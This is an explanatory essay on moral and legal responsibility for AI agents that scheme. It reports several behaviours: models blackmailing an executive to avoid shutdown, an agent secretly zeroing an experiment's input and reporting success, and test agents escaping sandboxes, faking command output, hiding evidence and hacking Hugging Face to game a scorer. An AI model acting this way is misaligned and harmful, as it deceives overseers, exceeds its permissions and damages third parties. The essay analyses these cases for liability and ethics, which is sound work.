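# Moral and legal responsibility for scheming AI systems

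## What is scheming, and what does it mean to be responsible or liable for it?

In research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), an AI system is said to scheme when it covertly pursues an aim that its developer or user did not intend, using deception or concealment. The term is mostly applied to AI agents, which are AI models that a company has connected to tools for actions such as running code, sending messages or paying bills. A scheming agent can cause losses to people who never dealt with it, through actions that no human chose.

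Under the law of the United States, the European Union and England, an AI system is not a legal person, so unlike a human being or a company, it cannot hold rights and duties, sue or be sued. Anyone who suffers a loss because of an AI system therefore has to find a person or company to hold liable. This is hard when the company that trained the model, the business that runs it and the customer who gave it a task can each say they did not ask for what it did.

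The definition concerns what a system does. An AI system pursues an aim when it keeps choosing steps that bring some result closer and tries another route when one fails, whether or not it understands or feels anything.

### Error, misuse, unauthorised action and scheming

Suppose a bakery pays for an online bookkeeping service. The service runs an AI agent built on a model that a separate AI company trained. The owner tells the agent to keep the flour deliveries coming and to hold spending below a monthly limit. The flour mill ships only after it is paid. Late in March, when the bakery has nearly reached its spending limit, the mill sends an invoice for $4,000.

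If the agent misreads the invoice and pays $400, it has made an error. If the owner tells it to forge a payment receipt and it does, this is misuse, and the dishonest plan is hers. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) calls the model's part in such a case harmful compliance. In one of the paper's simulations, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing down a company. It sent 11 investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, and later, at the founder's request, removed the record of a $35,000 transfer to the founder.

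Now suppose the bakery's owner is honest. The agent pays the mill from the account she keeps for taxes, which she has told it never to touch, and lists the payment in its evening summary. This is an unauthorised action, one that goes beyond the agent's permissions, but the owner can see it. If the agent instead sends the mill a forged receipt, marks the invoice as paid and tells the owner that everything is in order, it is scheming. She wanted flour she could afford but did not want the agent to commit fraud to get it, and its method works only as long as she and the mill do not find out.

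These differences matter legally because they determine who knew what. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), by lawyers at the US firm Alston & Bird, sorts break-ins by AI agents into three cases. In the first, a user orders the break-in, and the lawyers expect courts to treat the agent as the user's tool. In the second, a user gives a vague instruction that the agent fulfils by breaking in. In the third, the agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated. The lawyers think this third case would be the hardest to prosecute, because the main US statute against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires knowledge or intent.

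When an agent hides its overspending, the owner's ignorance helps her defence, whereas open overspending would put her on notice and letting it continue would count against her. Concealment also lets the mill's loss grow and makes the books that a court would consult unreliable. But a company that has already watched its models hide things will struggle to argue that the next case was not foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in its place would not have expected this kind of harm. Alston & Bird note that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change the analysis even where nobody intended the break-in.

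### What experiments have found

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested Claude Opus 4 and models from other developers in a simulated company. According to The Jerusalem Post, misconduct was most likely when a model faced replacement or a direct conflict between its assigned goals. In one run, Claude Opus 4 read internal emails suggesting it would soon be shut down, then threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. Blackmail and other insider-style misconduct appeared in up to 96% of the tested scenarios. Anthropic has since traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, and claims to have removed the behaviour completely from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Blackmail is an awkward example of scheming because the victim learns of it at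 once.

The 2026 experiments by Lynch and colleagues fit the definition better. Each of 12 models played a research agent at a fictional AI project whose team planned to remove the internal features linked to introspection from a model. The agent had objected, but the project lead had overruled it and restricted its posting rights. Nobody told the agent to interfere. Each model went through the scenario 20 times, and another AI model sorted the 240 transcripts by outcome.

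Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs, covertly in 11 of them. In one transcript, it replaced the experiment's key input with zeros, so that the run finished normally but changed nothing, and then reported that the run had completed successfully. When the project lead questioned it directly, it admitted the change and wrote, "I actively hid my actions to avoid detection." Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, acted covertly in one of its 20 runs. None of the other ten models acted covertly in their combined 200 runs.

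Open interference, in which a model blocked or altered the experiment without permission and told the team, was far more common. Ten of the 12 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, did this in 5 to 13 of their 20 runs.

The 96% rate from 2025 and the zero rates from 2026 come from different scenarios, so comparing them doesn't show that the problem has nearly gone. The 2026 rates also can't be assumed to apply to ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario by testing it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. The experiment does establish that a commercial model can sabotage work and misreport it without a human suggesting either.

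### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case outside a simulation also began as a test. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack using ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computers from which they were not supposed to reach the internet, and OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses in its public products.

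Many of the tasks had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from that group. The agents were not supposed to communicate, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI-testing organisation METR with the research group Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model, for about 5%.

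The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours they found a way to derive the flags without solving the tasks, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would check how they got the flags. They turned to Hugging Face mainly for clues about that scorer. Redwood Research and METR used AI tools to classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer. The effort was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the flags were obtained.

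According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and took full control of at least one. They gained administrator-level access to a cluster of servers and obtained credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories. They also used exposed logins for four accounts on other services. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets.

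Accounts of how long the incident lasted differ, mostly because they start counting at different points. OpenAI's technical report dates the agents' internet access from 8 July and the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* puts the hacking between 9 and 13 July and the agents' time on the internet at over four days. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an August opinion piece from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, also gives a figure of four days. None of these counts includes the later break-ins at OpenAI, where agents kept getting into the company's own research systems until 19 July.

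Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion first. The company announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), having already reported it to law enforcement but not yet knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in its research systems led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. This timeline supports what Reuters' sources said, as reported in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, that OpenAI did not know what had happened until after Hugging Face had contained the attack.

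On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test with reduced safeguards. It said the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", had escaped the test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and used stolen credentials to access test solutions. A week later it added that the unnamed model was a research prototype that it had never meant to release and had since deactivated.

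The August reports described earlier incidents that the first statement had left out. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the same kind of activity, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI paused its hacking tests after an outage in early July and resumed them on 7 July, the day before the agents got out again. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that in November the state's attorney general sued the company over the incident.

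### Was it scheming?

The break-in was plainly unauthorised. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found agents that wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task, and none that concluded the attack was part of it. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one agent wrote. A few agents declined to take part.

Whether it was also scheming depends on the deception, most of which was aimed at the scorer. The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their own work so that the scorer would accept a cheat as an honest solution. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent faked the displayed output of commands. Agents also looked for ways to erase earlier evidence, and they often reasoned about how to evade automated security checks at both companies. However, the fakes that the investigators found were small trials and easy to spot. Agents rarely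 reasoned about how to deceive people. In one of the clearest examples, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a bland, false description. No agent alerted a human, and only three to six seem to have considered it.

The cheating campaign meets the definition of scheming. The agents aimed to get a pass they had not earned, OpenAI did not intend that aim, and the agents used false records as part of their method. It makes little difference that they meant to deceive software, because an agent that forges a receipt to get past the mill's payment system deceives the mill even if no employee reads the receipt. The intrusion into Hugging Face grew out of this campaign, but taken alone it looks more like burglary than fraud.

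The finding that agents rarely tried to fool humans deserves some caution. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read them, and they warned that its summaries might be too charitable. OpenAI also decided which dates the investigators could examine and could redact non-public information, although METR reported no important redactions beyond those it marked.

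### Anthropic's disclosures

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and reported three incidents on 30 July. It added a fourth in a longer assessment in September. In all four, Claude models were doing hacking exercises that an outside partner had built. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

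Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, so these were unauthorised actions but not scheming. In July it said that the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation, but by September it considered that too strong. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was conclusive. Anthropic now describes the fault as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret the evidence in whichever way allows the task to continue. Any court that wants to know what an AI system "believed" will face the same difficulty, because the system's own statements are poor proof of it.

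### Responsibility, liability and the parties

Return to the bakery, and suppose the mill accepted the forged receipt and delivered $4,000 worth of flour that the bakery cannot pay for.

Someone is morally responsible for this if it is fitting to blame them for it, and liable if they have a legal duty to bear the consequences, usually by paying. People are often one without being the other. The owner may owe the mill its money despite having done nothing wrong. An engineer at the AI company who saw the model forge receipts in testing and kept quiet may deserve blame, even if no court ever orders her to pay.

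The mill's claim for its money falls under civil law and rests partly on the contract of sale. The mill may also sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. It could accuse the bookkeeping service of negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, for letting the agent issue receipts that nobody checked against the bank account. If a rule of strict liability applied, the mill would not have to show carelessness or intent. If a human bookkeeper had forged the receipt, the mill could have relied on vicarious liability, which makes one party liable for another's wrong, as an employer often is for an employee's.

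The word "agent" causes confusion because lawyers and engineers use it differently. In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. A human bookkeeper who orders flour for a bakery is an agent in this sense. Engineers also call some software an "agent", but that label does not make it a legal agent.

Criminal law exists to punish, and the state brings the case. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the mill in its civil suit generally only has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. Most crimes also require a mental element, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. A person who knowingly uses a forged receipt to get flour commits fraud, but the bakery's owner didn't know about the forgery.

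The Hugging Face incident raises questions of both criminal and civil liability. The company reported it to law enforcement, and Lieu's office published the view that a human who had done the same would have committed a felony. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets victims sue for their losses. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Lack of malice matters for blame and for most crimes, but much less for a negligence claim, which doesn't require malice. In California civil cases, according to Alston & Bird, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system generally cannot escape liability solely on the ground that the system acted autonomously.

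An AI system can involve three parties. The developer trains the model, the deployer uses the system in its own service or business, and the user gives it a task. In the bakery case these are the AI company, the bookkeeping service and the bakery, and each can blame the other two. In the July 2026 case, OpenAI trained the models, ran them and set the tasks, so it filled all three roles. The mill, which has a contract with the bakery but not with the other two firms, would have a harder time working out whom to sue.

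## Can an AI system be morally to blame, and if not, is anyone?

The mill's owner will want to know who is to blame for the forged receipt. Nobody at the bakery, the bookkeeping service or the AI company asked for it. The decision to forge it, if it was a decision, came from the AI agent.

Philosophers have argued about cases like this since the early 2000s, usually with elevators, military robots or self-driving taxis as examples and only recently with language models. They disagree about whether a machine can deserve blame and, if it can't, whether some human must be to blame for the harm or whether it can be nobody's fault.

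### The usual conditions for blame

A person is normally to blame only for what she can control. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. If she was driving responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault, she is not to blame for the damage. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that people are responsible only if they know the particular facts surrounding what they do and can choose freely among alternatives based on those facts.

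A toddler who pulls a cat's tail may have both control and knowledge. She moves her hand on purpose and expects the cat to yelp. We don't blame her as we would an adult, because she can't yet see the cat's pain as a reason to stop. Many philosophers therefore hold that blame also requires some ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them.

A further condition goes back to the English philosopher P. F. Strawson, whose 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment* explained responsibility through the feelings people have towards those who treat them well or badly. On this view, resentment is a response to ill will or indifference, so it fades when we learn that a woman stepped on our foot because somebody pushed her. We also don't fully resent some people because of who or how they are. The Open University's course material on Strawson gives a child and an addict as examples. We take what Strawson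 called the objective attitude towards such people, and ask how to treat, train or manage them. Engineers who retrain the model after it forges a receipt are taking this attitude towards it.

### How a scheming model compares

Scheming looks like controlled and knowing action. Gemini 3.1 Pro disguised its sabotage in Lynch and colleagues' simulation, and some agents in the Hugging Face attack noted that the company was outside their task. Neither case resembles a mechanical failure. Concealment is better evidence of knowledge than planning is, because hiding something from a person requires some information about what that person would object to. For example, an agent that leaves only the forbidden payment out of its evening summary is keeping track of its owner's wishes, whatever else is or isn't happening inside it.

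It is harder to say whether models respond to moral reasons. They discuss ethics fluently, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a good answer to a moral question doesn't show that a model has the understanding or concern that would normally lie behind it. The same model can also argue from several incompatible moral positions without holding any of them steadily.

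The 2026 incidents give mixed evidence about whether AI systems can respond to moral reasons. A few agents declined to join the attack on Hugging Face, so information about a boundary can change what a model does. Most carried on, but that alone doesn't prove they were unable to respond to moral reasons, since people also break rules they understand. Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 incident are more informative. If moral reasons influenced the model's behaviour in them, they had very little weight until the evidence that the internet was real became conclusive.

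Resentment raises a different problem, because a model may be unable to suffer from blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that holding someone responsible means seeing them as a proper subject of punishment or reward, and that punishment must make its subject suffer. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would not be punishment unless we took its suffering as seriously as a person's. If the robot later turned out to be innocent, we would have to feel that we had wronged it and owed it compensation. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever meet this standard.

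*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reaches a similar result without taking a position on consciousness. An accountant who thinks of hiding a payment knows that doing so may end her career. A model may predict the same investigation and dismissals, but it has no career or professional standing to lose, and retraining it afterwards only repairs a product. DeBardeleben also warns against trying to make penalties deter models by giving them a strong interest in their own survival, because such models might resist being shut down or conceal their defects.

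Sparrow's condition is stricter than ordinary blame requires. We blame people who are dead, and we can think a colleague is cruel without wanting her to suffer. A model that can't suffer may be impossible to punish but still open to a milder kind of blame, which is the kind that philosophers who defend blaming AI systems have in mind.

### The case for blaming the model

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed that a moral agent need not have a mind. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* summarises their argument. A system is an agent if it interacts with its environment, can change its own state and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can also cause moral good or evil. Some software meets these conditions and is therefore a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders call such a system accountable, meaning that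 people should correct or remove it if it is a source of harm, but they don't claim that it is responsible in the way a person is.

The definition is useful for deciding what to switch off, but it is too broad for judging whether the mill owner's resentment is fair. An elevator that learns when to wait on which floor would also meet the definition if it trapped someone.

List (2021) compares AI systems to companies. We blame a bank as well as its employees for a dishonest policy, even though the bank has no feelings. Like companies, AI systems are non-human, pursue goals and affect society. List tentatively concludes that under certain conditions they could be responsible agents, as companies are. If AI systems ever became conscious, they might have a stronger moral status, but he regards this as very hypothetical.

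The comparison with companies is less helpful than it first seems, because a model has no people inside it. A bank can respond to moral reasons through the people it contains, and anyone who resents the bank can blame its directors. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), points out that after the 2008 financial crisis the public was not satisfied with fines on banks and called for individual bankers to be punished.

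*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) gives the most detailed defence of the view that AI systems can be to blame. It considers only what philosophers call attributability, in which an act reveals something bad about whoever did it. If a woman steps on your foot because she wants to hurt you, it is fitting to think her cruel and to disapprove, but it doesn't follow that she deserves punishment or owes you an explanation.

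Their main example compares a human taxi driver with a self-driving taxi. Each cares only about profit, and each has learned to obey traffic rules except when nobody is watching. On a dark, narrow lane, each comes upon a man lying in the road. Running him over is the quickest way past and no one will find out, so each does it. The human driver is to blame because he is indifferent to the man's life. Altehenger and colleagues ask what the machine lacks that would make it wrong to judge it the same way.

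They answer the obvious objection, that a machine can be indifferent only as a figure of speech, with an account of blame from the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. On this account, an agent is blameworthy if its act is explained by a desire for something bad or by the lack of a desire for something good, such as not killing people. The taxi plainly has no desire to avoid killing, since it would have stopped if it had one.

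The argument then depends on whether the taxi has desires at all. Altehenger and colleagues go through four theories of what a desire is:

- If a desire is a disposition to do whatever seems likely to bring something about, the taxi has one for profit.
- If it is a state whose function is to cause such behaviour, the taxi qualifies again, because designers or a learning process can supply the function.
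- Arpaly and Schroeder themselves hold that to desire something is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward. A taxi that learns from its profits has that.
- If a desire is a tendency to feel pleasure, nobody yet knows whether a machine could have one.

A bookkeeping agent that keeps the flour deliveries coming and gives no weight to honesty seems to fit the account as well as the taxi does. But the theory of desire that Arpaly and Schroeder prefer fits many language models less well than it fits a taxi that keeps learning, because these models learn from rewards during training and then stay fixed after release. Such a model would have to qualify under one of the other theories.

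Altehenger and colleagues distinguish the taxi from a dog or a toddler on the grounds that a missing desire can explain an act only if the desire was a realistic possibility. Biology keeps a dog from acquiring a desire not to kill people, but the taxi's designers could have given it one. That makes the taxi a candidate for blame, and it is also at least as good a reason to blame the designers.

### The case against

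Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models choose anything. He argues that only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be responsible. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it and be able to regard its acts as its own. In his view, a language model meets neither requirement, so it isn't responsible.

Keshet compares a model's words to a thermometer's reading of 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. At each step a model calculates how probable every next word or word fragment is, and a program picks one, often partly at random, so the same request can produce an honest summary one time and a false one the next. Although this variation resembles choice, Keshet says that chance doesn't make anyone the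 author of an act. He thinks having the model write out its reasoning first doesn't make it an author either, because the same process generates the reasoning.

Keshet is right that randomness isn't authorship, but his description of training is incomplete. He says that models learn by predicting human text and never from their own sampled output. In reinforcement learning, however, a model generates its own attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever scores well. The actions of a model trained this way depend on more than the statistics of other people's sentences. This still doesn't show that its words mean anything to it, and it is difficult to see what behaviour could. Keshet allows that models may act as if they had commitments, so even a perfectly executed fraud would be consistent with his view. A better experiment on scheming therefore won't settle the dispute.

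*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) treats agency as a standing that people give one another when they keep track of who has promised what and who must answer for it. On this view, an AI system can't acquire that standing just by becoming more capable. The paper suggests that both camps are mistaken in treating agency as something a system has or lacks because of how it is built.

A machine with control and knowledge could still fail to be a moral agent. Other conditions often proposed include autonomy, consciousness and sensitivity to moral reasons. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä focus on autonomy and the machine's history. Even a robot with every capacity of a moral agent would have values that somebody else had engineered. A person would not be fully responsible for acting on values that a neuroscientist had secretly installed overnight,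 and they think the same is true of the robot.

### Does training excuse a model more than upbringing excuses a person?

People don't choose their upbringing, and we may blame an adult less for having had a brutal childhood, but we still blame them. Sparrow compares the programmers of an autonomous machine to parents, who aren't responsible for what their children do after leaving their care. This is partly because grown children have had time to examine what their parents taught them and reject some of it.

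A model gets no such period. The developer decides what it learns from and which behaviour earns a reward, tests the result, and can start again if it is bad. Parents have nothing like this control. In this respect, a model's training is a better excuse than an adult's upbringing.

But scheming means pursuing an aim that the developer or user did not intend, and the comparison with the neuroscientist works best when a manufacturer installs a bad value on purpose. Anthropic traced its models' blackmail to internet text about evil AI, which is more like a child picking something up from the neighbours. The model then can't be excused on the grounds that its maker told it to do this, although it still had no chance to reconsider what it had picked up.

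Either way, the reason for excusing the model is a reason to hold the company responsible. If a model is not to blame because others formed its character, those others had the control that the model lacked. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument therefore works against a developer that hopes to blame the machine. Keshet says explicitly that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions, and *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* likewise places it with those who delegate and design. But these people and institutions may not meet the conditions for blame either.

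### The responsibility gap

Matthias described this problem in 2004. He wrote that an ordinary machine's operating manual specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the consequences. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down her house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the candle's maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

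A machine that learns upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. The building's operator gave no such command. The manufacturer supplied a sound learning method but could not have predicted what the elevator would learn in this building. Matthias reaches the gap from such cases in several steps:

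1. People are responsible only for what they can sufficiently control and foresee.
2. A traditional programmer writes every instruction, so any error can be found, explained and put down to her.
3. In a neural network, the kind of program on which today's language models also run, the learned information sits in a mass of numerical weights that nobody can read directly. Its makers find out what it will do by testing it.
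4. A machine that goes on learning in use has to make mistakes in order to improve, and its surroundings shape it in ways its maker can't predict.
5. Often no human can supervise it, because it works too fast or has better information than the supervisor.
6. For a growing class of harms, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

He thinks society is unlikely to give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work. Society therefore has to deal with what he calls the responsibility gap.

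The fourth step fits current language models only loosely, since many don't change their weights after release. But an agent's behavior still depends on its surroundings, because it acts on the documents and messages it comes across. In the Hugging Face incident, these included messages from other agents. The fifth step fits scheming better than it fits an elevator, because a supervisor who is too slow can hire help, while one the agent is deceiving may not know she needs it.

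In Sparrow's version, an autonomous military aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has made no targeting error and has its own reasons, perhaps to avoid having to guard prisoners. He argues that the programmers aren't to blame if they warned the army that the system might attack the wrong targets. More fundamentally, an autonomous system can make choices that they neither encouraged nor predicted. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft out, as an officer does when firing long-range artillery. But if the aircraft really picks its own targets, she didn't control the choice she is being blamed for. Sparrow argues that the machine isn't responsible either, because it can't suffer punishment.

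Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too immature to be held responsible for what they do. He concludes that using the weapons is unethical, because we owe it even to our enemies that someone can be held responsible for their deaths.

The argument assumes that the more an act is attributable to one agent, the less anyone else can be responsible for it, but that isn't true of people. A shopkeeper who sells a knife to a customer who has just threatened to stab somebody shares the blame for the stabbing, although the customer acts freely. Human responsibility for an autonomous machine may likewise depend on what people knew when they deployed it.

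### The retribution gap

Danaher separates who should pay from who deserves to suffer. He thinks the first question is fairly easy, because the law can make a company pay even if it wasn't at fault, or insurance can cover the loss. Punishment is harder. People who have been wronged look for a culprit, and psychological studies suggest that they want punishment in proportion to guilt and care less about whether it will deter anyone.

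Guilt of this kind requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and ordinary carelessness isn't enough. Danaher doubts that a robot can have the necessary mental states. Its makers may not have known what it would do, and where they are partly at fault, each member of a large team bears only a little of the blame. Robots will continue to cause harm, so people will keep looking for culprits who don't exist. Danaher calls this mismatch the retribution gap.

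A strict believer in deserved punishment could answer that if nobody is guilty, nobody is escaping justice. Danaher accepts this, but he expects harm when people want to punish someone and nobody is guilty. The public may pick a scapegoat or lose faith in the law. But people who want punishment to be less about revenge may find others more willing to listen.

People might also direct their anger at the machine. In experiments cited in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), people sometimes did blame machines. Danaher thinks this would satisfy the urge to blame by tricking people, and that companies would have a reason to encourage it. If a firm gives its bookkeeping agent a name, a face and an apologetic manner, customers may complain less about the firm.

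### Replies to the gap

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) argues that the puzzle rests on a confusion. If we can trace the harm to people who are responsible for it, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame either, then nobody is to blame, and it is a mistake to demand a culprit. Likewise, we don't say that a lightning strike leaves a responsibility gap. Sebastian Köhler is also sceptical and treats such machines, however sophisticated, as instruments of the people who use them.

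Tigard's reasoning is valid, but a forged receipt, unlike lightning, is part of a plan to deceive a particular victim, and it exists because several companies expected to make money from the agent. The mill's owner may be wrong that somebody must be guilty, but before she gives up that idea, she can reasonably ask what those companies did. *Responsibility gaps and technology* argues that the dispute repeats an older one about how much weight Strawson's reactive attitudes should have in a theory of responsibility. Someone who takes resentment as a guide to who is responsible will find it harder to accept that nobody is.

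Other critics say responsibility requires less control than the gap's defenders assume. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander who doesn't choose an autonomous weapon's targets can still control whether it does harm, because she decides whether to use it. He also argues that people can be responsible because they are in command. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that responsibility is shared along the military chain of command. DeBardeleben applies a similar idea to the Hugging Face incident. No human directed each step, but people set the task, lowered the safeguards and relied on a barrier that failed. He objects to saying that the model "went rogue", because it was still pursuing the objective it had been given.

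Danaher illustrates the risk of this approach with the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the Allies executed for crimes his troops committed in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and Yamashita allegedly didn't know what the troops were doing. If commanders are held guilty regardless of what they knew, punishment will sometimes fall on people who don't deserve it. The approach is also harder to apply to technology companies than to armies, because several firms may each have contributed part of an agent, with nobody in command of the whole.

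People can also take responsibility for something that wasn't their fault. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) summarises Trystan Goetze's view that people have a kind of vicarious responsibility for what they have made because they are morally entangled with it. Kiener (2025) goes further and argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm.

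Under these proposals, someone would have to face the mill's owner, explain what happened and apologise, but that wouldn't make that person a wrongdoer. A chief executive who promised last year to answer for every forged receipt has a duty to the mill today, but her promise doesn't make her dishonest. Sparrow and Danaher could accept all of this and still say that no one deserves punishment.

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher's later paper, takes the opposite view and welcomes some gaps. Some decisions are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and handing them to a machine can spare people the burden of choosing. That may be good in some hospitals, but the argument doesn't apply to the bakery, where paying late or telephoning the mill would have wronged nobody.

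### A developer that knew

Suppose that before releasing its model, the AI company ran it through 1,000 simulated bookkeeping jobs. In four of them, the model forged a document and hid the forgery. A manager read the results and approved the release because the rate was low and a competitor was about to launch. Six months later, the bakery's agent forged the receipt.

The manager had no control over that forgery and had never heard of the bakery, but she did control the release, and she knew that the model sometimes deceived people in this kind of work. Matthias says that a statistic about how often a machine goes wrong can't guarantee against error, and so doesn't help us decide who is responsible. That is plausible if the question is who forged this receipt, but much less so if it is whether the manager should have released the model. If the test rate held in real use and customers gave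 the model a million jobs a month, she could expect about 4,000 forgeries each month. Matthias accepts in a footnote that a maker who doesn't properly advertise the dangers of a learning elevator might be responsible for selling it.

By Sparrow's reasoning, then, responsibility passes to the bookkeeping service if the company clearly warned it and it used the model anyway. Some responsibility surely does, especially if the service could have checked receipts against the bank account and didn't. But a warning is less useful against deception than against poor aim, because an army can watch where shells land, while the service has to look for behaviour that the model conceals. A warning that the model "may occasionally produce inaccurate documents" would not prompt the service to look for this. The company would have to say that the model forged and hid documents, and in what circumstances,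 and even then the mill would not have been warned.

Danaher objects to calling developers reckless for harms they could not reasonably have expected, but the manager could reasonably have expected this one. If the risk was also unjustified, the manager is reckless and deserves blame in the full sense. Whether it was justified depends on the alternatives. A competitor's launch date is a poor reason for exposing the mill to fraud, but releasing the model might have been reasonable if it committed fraud less often than human bookkeepers do and the service checked its work.

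The manager is guilty of recklessness with other people's money rather than forgery, because she didn't want anyone deceived. Others at the company may share the blame, such as an executive who told her not to delay, but not an engineer who reported the forgeries and argued against the release. Blaming people for recklessness may still not address everything the mill's owner resents, because she also resents the lie itself, which no human told. If Altehenger and colleagues are right, the owner can direct some of her disapproval at the model, but if Keshet is right, the recklessness is all there is to blame.

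If the company had tested thoroughly and found no forgeries, the manager would be much closer to the driver whose wheel came off, and Matthias's gap would be a real possibility. OpenAI was in a different position when it resumed its hacking tests in July 2026, because two earlier incidents had shown its staff that agents could reach the internet, even though they had not foreseen an attack on Hugging Face.

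## Who pays when a human employee schemes?

Courts have dealt with deceitful employees for centuries. Suppose a salesman at an office-supply company will get a $20,000 bonus if he wins a hospital's account. He uses an old password to get into a rival's files, copies its bid and undercuts it. He then deletes the copy and tells his manager that someone at the hospital hinted at the right price. The rival loses $300,000 in expected profit and spends $50,000 finding out how he got in.

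The company has a written policy against using competitors' confidential information, and nobody else there knew about the break-in. Like the bookkeeping agent that forged a receipt for the mill, the salesman got his employer something it wanted by a method it had forbidden, and hid the method.

### What happens to the salesman

The rival can sue him personally, since working for someone else is no defence to a tort. If the company is liable too, the rival can usually collect from either. The company could then try to recover the money from him, but he probably doesn't have $350,000.

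He may also face prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *Ticketmaster Pays $10 Million Criminal Fine for Intrusions into Competitor's Computer Systems*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, describes a similar case in which a man kept some passwords after leaving a rival ticket seller, and Ticketmaster staff used them to spy on the rival. Zeeshan Zaidi, who had run a Ticketmaster division, pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to commit computer intrusions and wire fraud.

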